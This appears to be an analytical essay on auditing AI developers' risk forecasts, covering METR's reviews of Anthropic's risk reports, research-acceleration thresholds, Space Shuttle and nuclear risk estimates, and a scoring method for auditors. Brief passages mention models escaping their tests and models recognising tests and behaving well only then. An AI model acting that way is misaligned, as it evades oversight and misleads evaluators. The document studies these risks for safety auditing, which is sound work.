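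Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best model at the time, scored near the top of most of the company's usual tests, so they were no longer informative. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees instead. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

METR obtained the questions for its review, published in May 2026. The lowest answer an employee could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Somebody who thought the chance was 1% and somebody who thought it was 45% would have ticked the same box. Even if every respondent had chosen it, the result would have shown only that they all put the chance below 50%. METR suggested adding an option such as "<1%" or letting people write in a number.

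Five of the 16 people initially chose a higher answer. Anthropic followed up selectively, contacting only these five, whose answers implied more risk. It reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

Calling back only the people who gave high answers can bias a survey even if everybody is honest. Suppose six people misread the question, and three answer too high and three too low. Their mistakes roughly cancel out. If the company then calls back only the people with high answers, it corrects those three mistakes and leaves the other three, so the survey understates the risk. METR considered this a minor problem in practice. It had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, although it saw only summaries of the conversations.

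One of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic still reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. In its original review, METR objected that this counted a missing response as a negative one. The other 15 participants put the chance below 50%, some of them after a follow-up. The mistake was small, but it also made the model look safer. METR dropped the objection from an updated version of the review because it expected Anthropic to correct the wording.

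The survey's wording may have biased the answers in the same direction. Its title named the safety level it was meant to rule in or out, and the key table covered abilities "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR also doubted that employees could judge these abilities accurately at all, because its own experiments had shown that people are bad at estimating how AI affects their work.

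METR raised a deeper objection to what the survey was about, pointing out that AI could speed up research enormously without replacing researchers. If models did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results, while people only decided what to study, progress could still become dangerously fast. By the autumn, METR and Anthropic were discussing this kind of acceleration.

Despite all this, METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It based this on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone.

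An auditor should count this forecast as a success, because the purpose of an audit is to compare judgements with outcomes. But the success is little reason to trust the method, since a survey like this could keep producing the same reassuring result until employees thought automation was more likely than not.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

By August, Anthropic was reporting how much AI had already accelerated its research. Its framework contains a threshold for this, which Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, summarises in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). A company reaches it when two conditions hold:

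1. Its models' overall capabilities are improving, or it expects them to improve, twice as fast as they did in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to AI research.
2. Automation by AI is a plausible cause, as opposed to extra computing power or other inputs.

In the public version of its August report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read a private version, in which the central estimate was just below two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up by a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

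METR has a good point, because the public statement would have been literally accurate whether the figure was 1.97 or 1.2. With the threshold at two, readers needed to know how close the company was to it.

If a developer were deliberately misrepresenting risk, an auditor would expect its published estimate to be more reassuring than its private one. Anthropic's estimates fit that pattern only weakly, because they differed very little, Anthropic suspected that the private figure was too high, and the company gave METR the document that revealed the difference.

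In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. However, METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, and so doubted Anthropic's judgement that they had not.

The other assessment, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was an 11-week investigation of how fast Anthropic was progressing. METR's staff studied internal test scores, computing budgets and staffing data, and interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. Most of the METR staff concluded that by October 2026 the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised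 if it were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The uncertainty comes mostly from the choice of method. METR's main analysis used an index that combines many benchmarks and produced an estimate of 1.9, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. That range covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions about how hard the tasks are, the estimate could be between 1.1 and 2.9. The estimate falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes other companies' models, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). METR tentatively put AI's share of the acceleration at about 80%. Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

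Even a firm estimate that the pace of progress had doubled wouldn't settle whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold, because METR compared recent progress with the earlier average, while the threshold compares it with the best sustained stretch. Suppose, again using invented figures, that a company's index rose by an average of 10 points a year over the earlier period and by 12 points a year in its best sustained stretch. If the index now rises by 20 points a year, progress is twice as fast as the average but only 1.67 times as fast as the best stretch. METR did consider whether a slow period before late 2025 had exaggerated the increase. The threshold also refers to overall capabilities, while METR's evidence is strongest for tasks with clear answers.

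Cotra, who didn't work on the investigation, thought its results showed that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Sam McCandlish, the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

Other figures measure different things and are not comparable with the threshold. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. The company also reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated from the code figure that coding agents had more than doubled a typical Anthropic researcher's output, assuming that the code was as good as before. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed. Even if researchers get twice as much done, the company's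 models do not necessarily improve twice as fast, because many experiments still have to wait for computing power and some fail.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic described the same threshold differently in its share prospectus. It wrote there that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, as Cotra reported in early November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds another figure, from the system card for Claude Opus 5.5. (Zvi Mowshowitz is the blogger thezvi.) Together the statements look like this:

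| Document | Period | Acceleration or closeness to the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Risk report, public version | To 15 July 2026 | "Not yet by a factor of 2" |
| Risk report, private version | To 15 July 2026 | Just below two, plausibly above |
| Opus 5.5 system card | Late September 2026 | At least 1.5 |
| Share prospectus | Autumn 2026 | "May imminently meet" the threshold |
| METR's assessment | October 2026 | About two, on well-specified tasks |

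These statements don't contradict each other. "At least 1.5" includes two, and a company just short of a threshold in July could well be about to reach it by autumn. But someone who read only the public risk report would have thought the threshold was further away than someone who read only the prospectus would have.

The incentives could explain this, because a risk report helps to justify the company's decisions while a prospectus protects it from lawsuits. The passage of time could explain it equally well. Comparing two documents written in the same week would help distinguish these explanations. The closest comparison is between the public and private risk reports, which cover the same period. The private report's wording is nearer to the prospectus's.

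The prospectus is not necessarily the better forecast, since "may imminently", like its other warnings, is too vague to score.

### A threshold that moved

Anthropic's change to its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons shows why an auditor needs the original wording. The threshold used to apply to AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make such weapons. Before the August report, Anthropic changed it to apply to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The report said that the company's models might significantly help such people but did not meet the new threshold.

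The models had arguably met the old definition. A hypothetical forecast in February that they would not meet it by August could therefore be wrong under that definition but right under the new one.

There may be good reasons for the change, since "significantly help" is vague enough that a good textbook might qualify. thezvi thought that replacing experts was a reasonable main concern, but worried that the company would now consider only that risk. The blogger also expects developers to keep rewriting a threshold whenever a model crosses it without seeming to cause harm. If that happens, records of crossed thresholds will make developers look better at forecasting than they are.

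### Other companies and exaggerated risks

A similar record is harder to compile for other developers. OpenAI has had incidents at least as serious as Anthropic's, including models that escaped from their tests and a hack of the AI company Hugging Face, which thezvi attributes to a series of failures at OpenAI. To count these as forecasting errors, an auditor would need to find what OpenAI had predicted about those models in its own safety documents, because the incidents alone don't show that the company had said they wouldn't happen.

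Developers also seem to have exaggerated some risks. In the best-known case, in 2019, OpenAI announced a text generator called GPT-2 but withheld the largest version because people might use it to produce fake news or spam. It released smaller versions in stages and the full model nine months after the announcement, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. GPT-2 is tiny by today's standards, and the feared surge in fake text did not follow its release.

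OpenAI probably overestimated the risk in this case, but that isn't clear. It had said that it was unsure, and a developer can delay a release under uncertainty without predicting harm. Misuse of a text generator is also hard to detect, so some may have gone unnoticed.

Anthropic has made a bolder prediction about the whole field, that "powerful AI" will arrive by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tries to define this precisely enough to check whether it comes true, and puts the chance at around 6%. It also gives Anthropic some credit for making predictions at all. If the date passes without such a system, Anthropic will have overestimated how fast dangerous capabilities arrive, whereas self-serving optimism would lead it to underestimate this. But the forecast is a poor test of whether the company's release decisions rest on optimistic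 estimates, because it doesn't help to justify releasing any particular model and may even help to attract investors.

### Outside forecasters were wrong too

Even if developers underestimated how fast AI would advance in 2026, the error would be evidence of self-interest only if people without a product to sell had forecast it more accurately, and several of them did not.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives one of the clearest examples. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a human expert would take on software tasks that the model completes about half the time. In mid-January 2026 the best measured model had a time horizon of about five hours. Cotra predicted that the best time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

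By early March, METR had estimated the time horizon of Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. Cotra had expected time horizons to grow from 5 hours to 24 over the year, which is about 2.3 doublings. Growth from 5 hours to 12 is about 1.3 doublings, so more than half of the expected growth had happened before the spring. The estimate was very uncertain, with a range from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test such a model. Cotra nevertheless concluded that the forecast already looked much too conservative.

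Her method was sensible. She started from the long-run trend, in which time horizons doubled a little less than twice a year, and adjusted it upwards because growth might be speeding up. This is close to the remedy Kahneman and Tversky recommended for the planning fallacy. Her estimate was too low because she adjusted too little for how quickly things were changing.

The AI Futures Project, a group known for expecting very rapid progress, also said agentic coding had advanced faster than it expected in early 2026. One of its forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo, had thought AI would need to complete tasks three years long with 80% reliability before it could automate coding. After seeing Opus 4.6, he lowered this to one year.

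Later in the year, the acceleration at Anthropic surprised many of the same outsiders. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's team had not expected a substantial one, according to Mowshowitz. Mowshowitz was not surprised, and argued that the companies had been saying for months that progress was accelerating.

A simple way to separate developers' bias from errors that everybody makes is to subtract one from the other:

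developer's excess optimism = developer's error − outsiders' error on the same question

If developers and outsiders both underestimate the speed of progress by 30%, the developers' excess error is zero. A regulator would still have to allow for the 30% underestimate, but replacing the company's forecasters with independent ones wouldn't reduce it.

So far, the pace of research is the only question in these cases on which we can even roughly compare a developer's estimate with an outsider's. Anthropic's private estimate in August, just below two, was much closer to METR's later figure than Greenblatt's forecast was. This is some evidence against a large bias inside the company. But the comparison is unfair to Greenblatt, who was predicting the year ahead, while Anthropic was describing its own recent performance using data that nobody outside had seen. A developer with that advantage should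 do much better than outsiders, and a regulator would have reason to be suspicious if it only matched them.

There is no such comparison for the filter gap. Outsiders couldn't have made a forecast about contractor platforms that the company hadn't mentioned.

### The tally so far

Putting the cases together gives the following record:

| Judgement | What happened later | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|
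| Anthropic, 2025: "very low" risk of sabotage | Nothing that could settle it | Unknown |
| Anthropic, February 2026: "very low" risk from known chemical and biological weapons | Anthropic changed the rating to "low" after finding the filter gap | Too optimistic |
| Anthropic, February 2026: "very low" risk from misalignment | The higher August rating covers newer models | Unknown |
| Anthropic, February 2026: "very low" risk from automated research | METR rejected the evidence but agreed with the conclusion | None found |
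| Anthropic, August 2026: research faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2" | METR thought the models had plausibly crossed the threshold by July | Possibly too optimistic |
| Anthropic: powerful AI by early 2027 | Not yet due | Undecided |
| OpenAI, 2019: full GPT-2 too risky to release at once | No strong evidence of misuse | Probably too pessimistic |

There is one clear error towards optimism, one possible one, and one probable error towards pessimism, made by a different company seven years ago. These are far too few to establish a tendency. If errors were equally likely in either direction, five in a row towards optimism would happen by chance about 3% of the time, so a regulator would want at least five before ruling out luck. If one error was towards pessimism, the regulator would need about seven out of eight to be towards optimism. The errors would also have to be independent. Two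 of the judgements in the table concern automated research at the same company within six months, so they provide less evidence than two separate cases.

The direction of the errors is also less informative than it looks, because almost any correction to a "very low" rating will make the developer look too optimistic. Like the mines' forecasts of acceptable water quality, such a rating can hardly turn out to be too pessimistic, and companies rarely investigate whether a safeguard worked better than they had claimed. The share of "very low" ratings that later needed correcting would be more useful, but calculating it requires knowing how many have been properly checked.

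Checking has been patchy even at Anthropic. METR's review of the February report covered only automated research and left out both chapters on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic itself found the one clear error, which was in a part of the report METR had not reviewed.

Nothing in the table comes from Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Anthropic appears most often partly because it publishes so much about its own failures. It has said it does this partly to get other developers to look for the same gaps, and in August The Next Web observed that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. A regulator that ranked companies by their known errors would put Anthropic last and discourage other developers from looking for their own.

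## Why very rare disasters cannot be used to score forecasts

Anthropic has rated several catastrophic risks "very low", and no catastrophe has followed. This is only weak evidence that the ratings were accurate. If every release of a new model carried a 1% risk of catastrophe, which few people would call very low, there would still be about a 60% chance of fifty releases in a row without one.

### How many safe releases it takes

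Suppose each release has the same probability *p* of leading to a catastrophe, and the releases are independent of one another. The probability that *n* releases all go safely is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To rule out a given *p* at 95% confidence, *n* must be large enough that such a clean record would occur no more than 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*)

Medical researchers use the same formula for small trials in which no patient was harmed, as *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* explains. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies it to safety tests of AI models. The last column of the table assumes that developers worldwide release 50 frontier models a year. That number is a guess, but 20 or 100 would lead to much the same conclusion.

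| Risk per release to rule out | Safe releases needed | Time needed at 50 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 6 years |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 60 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 600 years |

Even these figures are too optimistic, because the releases aren't independent. One developer's models tend to share training methods and safeguards, so a mistake in one is likely to recur in the others. Kaur uses a standard correction for a similar problem with test prompts written from the same template, dividing *n* by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the average size of a family and ρ is the correlation within it. If 50 models came in families of ten, they would be equivalent to about 26 independent trials with a correlation of 0.1, and about nine with a correlation of 0.5. The correction is only approximate, and it doesn't account for newer models being more capable, which makes the safety record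 of older ones less relevant.

A billion safe conversations with a developer's models are far more than 2,995 safe trials, but the risk per conversation also has to be far smaller. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives surgeons an approximation: after *n* operations without a complication, the true rate could still be as high as 3/*n*. After a billion safe conversations, the rate of catastrophes could therefore be three in a billion, and at that rate we would expect three in the next billion conversations. Counting conversations instead of years doesn't help, because a year without a catastrophe can't rule out an average of three a year, however many conversations it included.

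Aircraft engineers work with much smaller numbers, aiming to keep catastrophic failures below one per billion flight-hours. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) points out that this rate is a target for the safety argument, not a measurement. Measuring it directly would take about three billion flight-hours without a catastrophe. Engineers can instead argue from long experience with parts and systems that change slowly, which AI developers don't have.

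### The Space Shuttle

NASA's managers made a forecast of this kind about the Space Shuttle, and a shuttle was lost early enough for people to score it. After the shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, killing its crew, the physicist Richard Feynman recorded the estimates he found at NASA in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. Working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100 per flight. Managers put it at 1 in 100,000, which implies that NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

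Challenger was lost on the programme's 25th flight. The 24 safe flights before it provided almost no evidence about whether the engineers or the managers were right. Such a run had a 79% chance of happening if the engineers' figure was correct and was almost certain if the managers' figure was correct, so it favoured the managers by odds of only about 1.3 to 1. The loss of Challenger then favoured the engineers by 1,000 to 1.

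According to Jones's *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, the shuttles eventually made 133 successful flights and suffered two losses. The engineers' estimate implied 1.35 losses over those 135 flights. The actual number was about 1.5 times that, a difference that could easily be chance. The managers' estimate implied 0.00135 losses, and the actual number was nearly 1,500 times that.

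The engineers may have been too optimistic as well. In 2011 NASA used thirty years of experience to recalculate the shuttle's initial risk. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) gives the result as 1 in 12 for the first flight. *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (Pearlman, 2011) quotes a newspaper report that put the risk slightly higher, at 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16, falling to 1 in 90 by 2011. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) found that the risk barely fell over the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with its main causes, and fell substantially only after events such as the two shuttle losses.

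These recalculated figures are also hard to check. If the risk on each early flight was 1 in 10, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row was only about 8%. Either the early crews were lucky or the recalculated risk is somewhat too high.

NASA had better evidence before 1986. Solid-fuel rockets had failed on 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier flights, or about 1 in 24. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for a mature design, and that special care might get the rate just below 1 in 100. Officials objected that the earlier rockets had carried no people. Jones describes an earlier study that found a booster failure rate of about 1 in 40, after which NASA chose to assume 1 in 1,000 or even 1 in 10,000. The Air Force complained that this was done "apparently per sponsor direction".

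The sociologist Diane Vaughan, whose work Jones summarises, concluded that the decision to launch Challenger came from mistakes and not from misconduct such as strategic misrepresentation. Managers had followed their own rules and sincerely believed that the risk was acceptable. NASA's analysts seem to have been too pessimistic in the past. During the Apollo programme they put the chance of success below 5%, and NASA's administrator stopped the risk analysis because he feared the effect of such numbers. Apollo then reached the Moon without losing anyone in space. Jones credits the enormous effort that went into safety. If that is right, the forecast could have been reasonable when the analysts made it.

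The most useful warnings came from parts that had partly failed. Hot gas had eroded the O-rings, the rubber seals in the shuttle's boosters, on several earlier flights. On one flight, the erosion reached a third of the depth at which a seal had failed in an experiment, and officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that the designers had intended no erosion at all. A new bridge with a crack a third of the way through a beam has no safety factor, even though it is still standing.

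He used the same kind of evidence to estimate the risk from the main engines. They had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, but only three of those failures came in the second half of that time. He guessed that there would be at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. Each engine ran for about 500 seconds per mission, so the risk was about 1 in 500 per engine per mission. The estimate is crude, but it is based on recorded failures.

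Others' estimates of the total risk from the engines varied widely:

| Who made the estimate | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| NASA managers | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| An independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

Neither shuttle loss came from the main engines. But if the true risk of an engine disaster had been 1 in 300 per flight throughout, there would still have been a 64% chance of completing 135 flights without one. So we can't tell from the programme's whole history whether the Marshall engineers or the managers were closer.

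### Nuclear reactors

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first detailed modern attempt to calculate the risk of a nuclear accident by listing the sequences of failures that could cause one, estimating the probability of each, and adding up the probabilities. The study put the chance of a core melt, in which a reactor's fuel overheats and melts, at 1 in 20,000 per year for an American commercial reactor.

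Benjamin and colleagues compared this with the worldwide record. Three accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, had melted a commercial reactor's core in about 15,000 reactor-years. The forecast implied 0.75 accidents, so there were four times as many as expected. If the forecast had been right, the chance of three or more accidents would have been about 4%. This is fairly good evidence that the study was too optimistic, but with so few accidents, the true rate could be anywhere from slightly below the forecast to about twelve times the forecast.

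The ratio also depends on what one counts:

| What to count | Melts or accidents | Reactor-years | Observed-to-expected ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accidents | 3 | 15,000 | 4 |
| Accidents up to and including Chernobyl | 2 | 4,000 | 10 |
| Each of Fukushima's three melted reactors separately | 5 | 15,000 | 6.7 |
| Only accidents from risks already known | 1 | 15,000 | 1.3 |

Benjamin and colleagues use the first two rows to conclude that the true risk in 1975 was 4 to 10 times the forecast. The higher figure is doubtful, because ending the count soon after an accident exaggerates the rate. One could also object to the whole comparison, since the forecast was for American reactors and, of the accidents counted, only Three Mile Island happened in the United States.

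The last row of the table partly defends the study. At Three Mile Island, poor instruments in the control room turned a fault into a core melt, a problem the study hadn't included. Chernobyl resulted from operators' actions that risk analyses of the time didn't cover. Benjamin and colleagues count only Fukushima as a known risk, though they acknowledge that some would dispute even that. On this view, the analysts did well on the dangers they listed, but a government deciding whether to license reactors needs to know the total risk, which the study probably underestimated because of what it left out.

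### Scoring near misses

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) studies *precursors*, lesser failures that would each be one step on the way to a disaster, so that it can learn about risk without waiting for core melts. It set up a programme to do this in 1979, on the advice of a group that had reviewed the Reactor Safety Study. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* describes how staff go through plants' operating records and score each event by the probability that the core would have been damaged, given what had already gone wrong. If a fault only left a plant more vulnerable for a while, its score is the amount it added to the probability of core damage, and it counts as a precursor if that amount is at least one in a million.

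Most precursors are mundane. One in 2024 was an oil leak from an emergency diesel generator at the FitzPatrick plant, caused by a failed gasket. The programme still publishes yearly results, most recently in the *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* (2026).

Suppose that 100 reactors run for a year and the scores of all their precursors add up to 0.005. That suggests a risk of core damage of about 0.005 ÷ 100, or 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. A regulator could compare this with the forecast after one year, even if no core had been damaged. But each score depends on an estimate of how well the remaining protections would have worked. If the analysts are wrong about those protections, both the forecast and its test will be wrong in the same direction.

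AI has had precursors too. In one, Anthropic had no bioweapon filters on contractors' chats for eleven months. A regulator couldn't have scored this the way the NRC scores precursors, because nobody had published probabilities for the further steps needed for a disaster.

### Splitting a claim into steps

A regulator could ask AI developers to break a claim about disaster into steps that each fail often enough for the failures to be counted, and to give a probability for each step. Engineers already do this in subset simulation, which calculates a tiny probability as a product of moderate ones. *SCARCE* (2026) adapts it to AI failures such as a model's safety filter letting through something it should block. Ziosi and colleagues describe a similar approach that researchers have applied to nine models of cyberattack risk, breaking each attack into a sequence of events.

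Suppose a developer claims that only 1 in 10,000 serious requests for help with a weapon will get a useful answer without anyone at the company noticing. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) For that to happen, three safeguards must fail:

1. The filter lets the request through (5% of the time).
2. An automatic monitor doesn't flag the conversation (10%).
3. A person who later reviews the account's records misses it (2%).

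Multiplying the three gives 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.02 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000.

If an auditor sent 3,000 test requests through the whole system, the expected number of complete failures would be 0.3, so seeing none would prove little. If the auditor instead ran 1,000 tests on each safeguard, the forecast would imply about 50, 100 and 20 failures. A filter that failed 100 times instead of 50 would show that the developer had been too optimistic about it.

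### When one fault disables everything

Multiplying the percentages is valid only if each one applies to the requests that got past the earlier safeguards. Testing the safeguards separately can miss a shared weakness, such as a setting that switches off the filter, the monitor and the logs that the reviewer relies on.

Suppose this setting is wrongly applied to 1% of requests. All three safeguards fail on those requests, while the other 99% get the protection the developer described. The true rate of complete failure is then 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01, or about 1 in 99, which is about 100 times the rate the developer claimed.

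Whether an auditor would discover this depends on how the tests work:

| | Separate tests with everything switched on | Separate tests on the live system | Following the same requests through the live system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter fails | 5% | 6% | 6% |
| Monitor fails | 10% | 10.9% | 25% |
| Reviewer fails | 2% | 3% | 68% |
| Product | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 5,200 | About 1 in 99 |

Separate tests on the live system make each safeguard look only about one percentage point worse than claimed, which an auditor could easily dismiss as noise. The auditor would have to follow the same requests through every safeguard to see that the monitor misses a quarter of what gets past the filter, and that the reviewer misses most of what remains. This works only if the test requests go through the channels where the setting is wrong, and an auditor who didn't know about contractors' platforms wouldn't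 have tested them.

One problem can also affect several nuclear reactors at once. A generator part failed at Susquehanna in 2024, and the NRC's list records the failure against both of the plant's reactors. At Fukushima, a single tsunami disabled the backup power of several reactors. Ziosi and colleagues list dependence between steps as an unsolved problem in modelling AI risk.

A more worrying common cause is a model that can distinguish tests from real use. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that models now do this more often, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, all tests of its behaviour could understate the risk, and running more of them wouldn't help.

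### Steps that nobody can test

Some steps towards disaster can't be tested. In the weapon example, an auditor can measure how often a dangerous request gets an answer, but not how often a person with that answer would go on to kill thousands of people. There are very few past cases to learn from, so a developer's estimate for this last step remains a judgement. If it is ten times too low, so is the estimate of the total risk.

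An auditor also cannot measure the steps in a scenario that nobody has thought of. Benjamin and colleagues estimated how much such omissions had mattered in the past. They found that just before the Challenger flight, the shuttle's real risk was about five times what a detailed analysis of the known dangers would have shown. This ratio was about ten for the early Soviet Soyuz rockets, which were developed in a great hurry, and about one for the American Delta, which used proven technology from an older rocket. AI seems more like Soyuz than Delta in this respect, but these ratios come from a handful of programmes in which rockets failed often enough to study.

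For failures that do show up in testing, statisticians can estimate how many kinds are still missing. The classic method counts the kinds that have appeared exactly once. If there are 12 of these after 1,000 test sessions, the chance that the next session will reveal a new kind is about 12 in 1,000. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) developed a version that gives an upper limit on this chance, and tried it on records of AI coding agents at work. The limit stays valid even if a developer checks it after every session and stops testing as soon as it is low enough.

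This method is valuable for ordinary failures, but it can't show that a catastrophe is very unlikely. It needs test sessions that resemble real use, or a known way to adjust for the difference, but nobody knows how often a determined attacker will appear or what they will try. It also puts an upper limit on how often new kinds of failure occur, but not on how bad they are. A 0.1% chance per session of an unfamiliar failure may be acceptable if the worst result is a broken spreadsheet, but not if it could be an epidemic.

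## How a regulator could audit forecasts after the fact

Catastrophes are too rare to score, so an audit has to use forecasts that resolve more often, such as whether a filter will hold or when a model will reach a threshold. The method can mostly copy the environmental audits, as long as it also records the direction of each error. A regulator could proceed in eight steps:

1. Collect all the safety documents from a given period, in the versions first published, and list every forecast in them.
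2. Have two people, working separately and without knowing what happened later, classify each forecast by type, importance and whether anyone could resolve it.
3. Write a resolution rule for each forecast, stating what would count as its coming true, by what date and according to whose data.
4. Report the share of forecasts that nobody can audit, separating vague wording from missing data.
5. Collect the outcomes.
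6. Calculate the average error and the observed-to-expected ratio.
7. Repeat the calculation with more weight on the important forecasts, using the classification from step 2.
8. Publish the results with the list of forecasts and the rules, so that others can redo the scoring.

The best time for the first three steps is soon after a document comes out, before anyone knows the outcomes. The version matters because developers sometimes revise their reports. METR expected Anthropic to revise its February risk report and wrote an updated review to match, but still recommended that readers use the original.

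An auditor would have to decide which claims to count as separate forecasts. The misalignment chapter of Anthropic's August report contains eight numbered claims, two of which have four sub-claims each. Scoring all sixteen separately would count some events several times. For example, one main claim is that Anthropic is "very unlikely" to have missed severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in general. The four sub-claims give different reasons for believing this, and each supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". If the company later found such misalignment, all five claims would look wrong because of one event, so the auditor should count them as one forecast.

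The two coders also need to agree more often than they would by chance. Suppose each calls 80 out of 100 forecasts resolvable, and they give the same answer on 84. If they had assigned labels at random in the same proportions, they would have agreed 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, is (0.84 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or 0.5. This means they achieved only half the possible improvement over chance, so the regulator should probably clarify its definitions and have them start again.

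Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks talk of auditing is premature. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are "far too high-level and imprecise" to verify or disprove. She would rather have outside investigators produce more evidence about the risk. She is probably right that auditors could score few forecasts in a first audit. But publishing the share they couldn't score would still be useful, because it would show how bad the problem is and give developers a reason to write more precise forecasts.

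### Forty safeguards

As an invented example, suppose a batch of documents contains 40 auditable forecasts, each giving a safeguard a 10% chance of failing within six months. The expected number of failures is four. If ten safeguards fail, the observed-to-expected ratio is 2.5 and the average error is 15 percentage points. Ten or more failures would have only about a 0.5% chance of happening if the 10% figures were right and the safeguards failed independently.

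This is strong evidence of optimism, but the size of the error is uncertain. With ten failures out of 40, the true failure rate could plausibly be between 13% and 41%, so the developers may have understated the risk by a factor of anywhere from 1.3 to 4.

The evidence is also much weaker if the safeguards share components or if many forecasts were unauditable:

| Assumption | Expected failures | Observed failures | Ratio | Chance of at least this many |
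|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 independent safeguards | 4 | 10 | 2.5 | 0.5% |
| Eight groups of five that always fail together | 4 | 10 | 2.5 | 19% |
| 20 more safeguards that nobody could audit, none of which failed | 6 | 10 | 1.7 | 7% |

The ten failures in the second row are only two events, so an auditor should find out why each safeguard failed before calculating any odds. The third row uses the most favourable assumption about the forecasts that can't be audited. That assumption is unlikely to be true, but a regulator could publish the resulting ratio as a lower limit.

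Weighting can change the result even more. Suppose four of the 40 safeguards protect against mass-casualty weapons and count ten times as much as the others. The expected weighted total is then 7.6. If three of the ten failures are among those four, the observed total is 37 and the ratio is 4.9. If none are, the ratio is 1.3. One more failure among the four would raise the ratio by 1.3, so the regulator should publish the weighted and unweighted results together.

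### Outcomes that are hard to score

An audit can understate developers' optimism if it counts warnings that led them to fix a safeguard before it failed. Suppose that, in addition to the 40 forecasts above, the developers had said that five other safeguards each had an 80% chance of failing, and had repaired all five in time. Expected failures would rise from four to eight while observed failures stayed at ten, so the ratio of observed to expected failures would fall from 2.5 to 1.25. The developers would look almost unbiased, although their errors on the original 40 forecasts would be the same.

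One possible solution is for AI developers to forecast outcomes both with and without mitigation, as most of the American mine assessments did. An auditor could then score the forecast whose assumption about mitigation matched what the developer did. If a document contains only the warning, the auditor should record the failure as prevented and leave it out of the ratio.

Developers could abuse this rule by making a trivial change and claiming that it prevented a failure. The auditor should ask for a record of the change and evidence that it worked. Such claims are easier to check in AI than in construction, because the auditor can often attack a stored copy of the old safeguard and see whether it would have failed.

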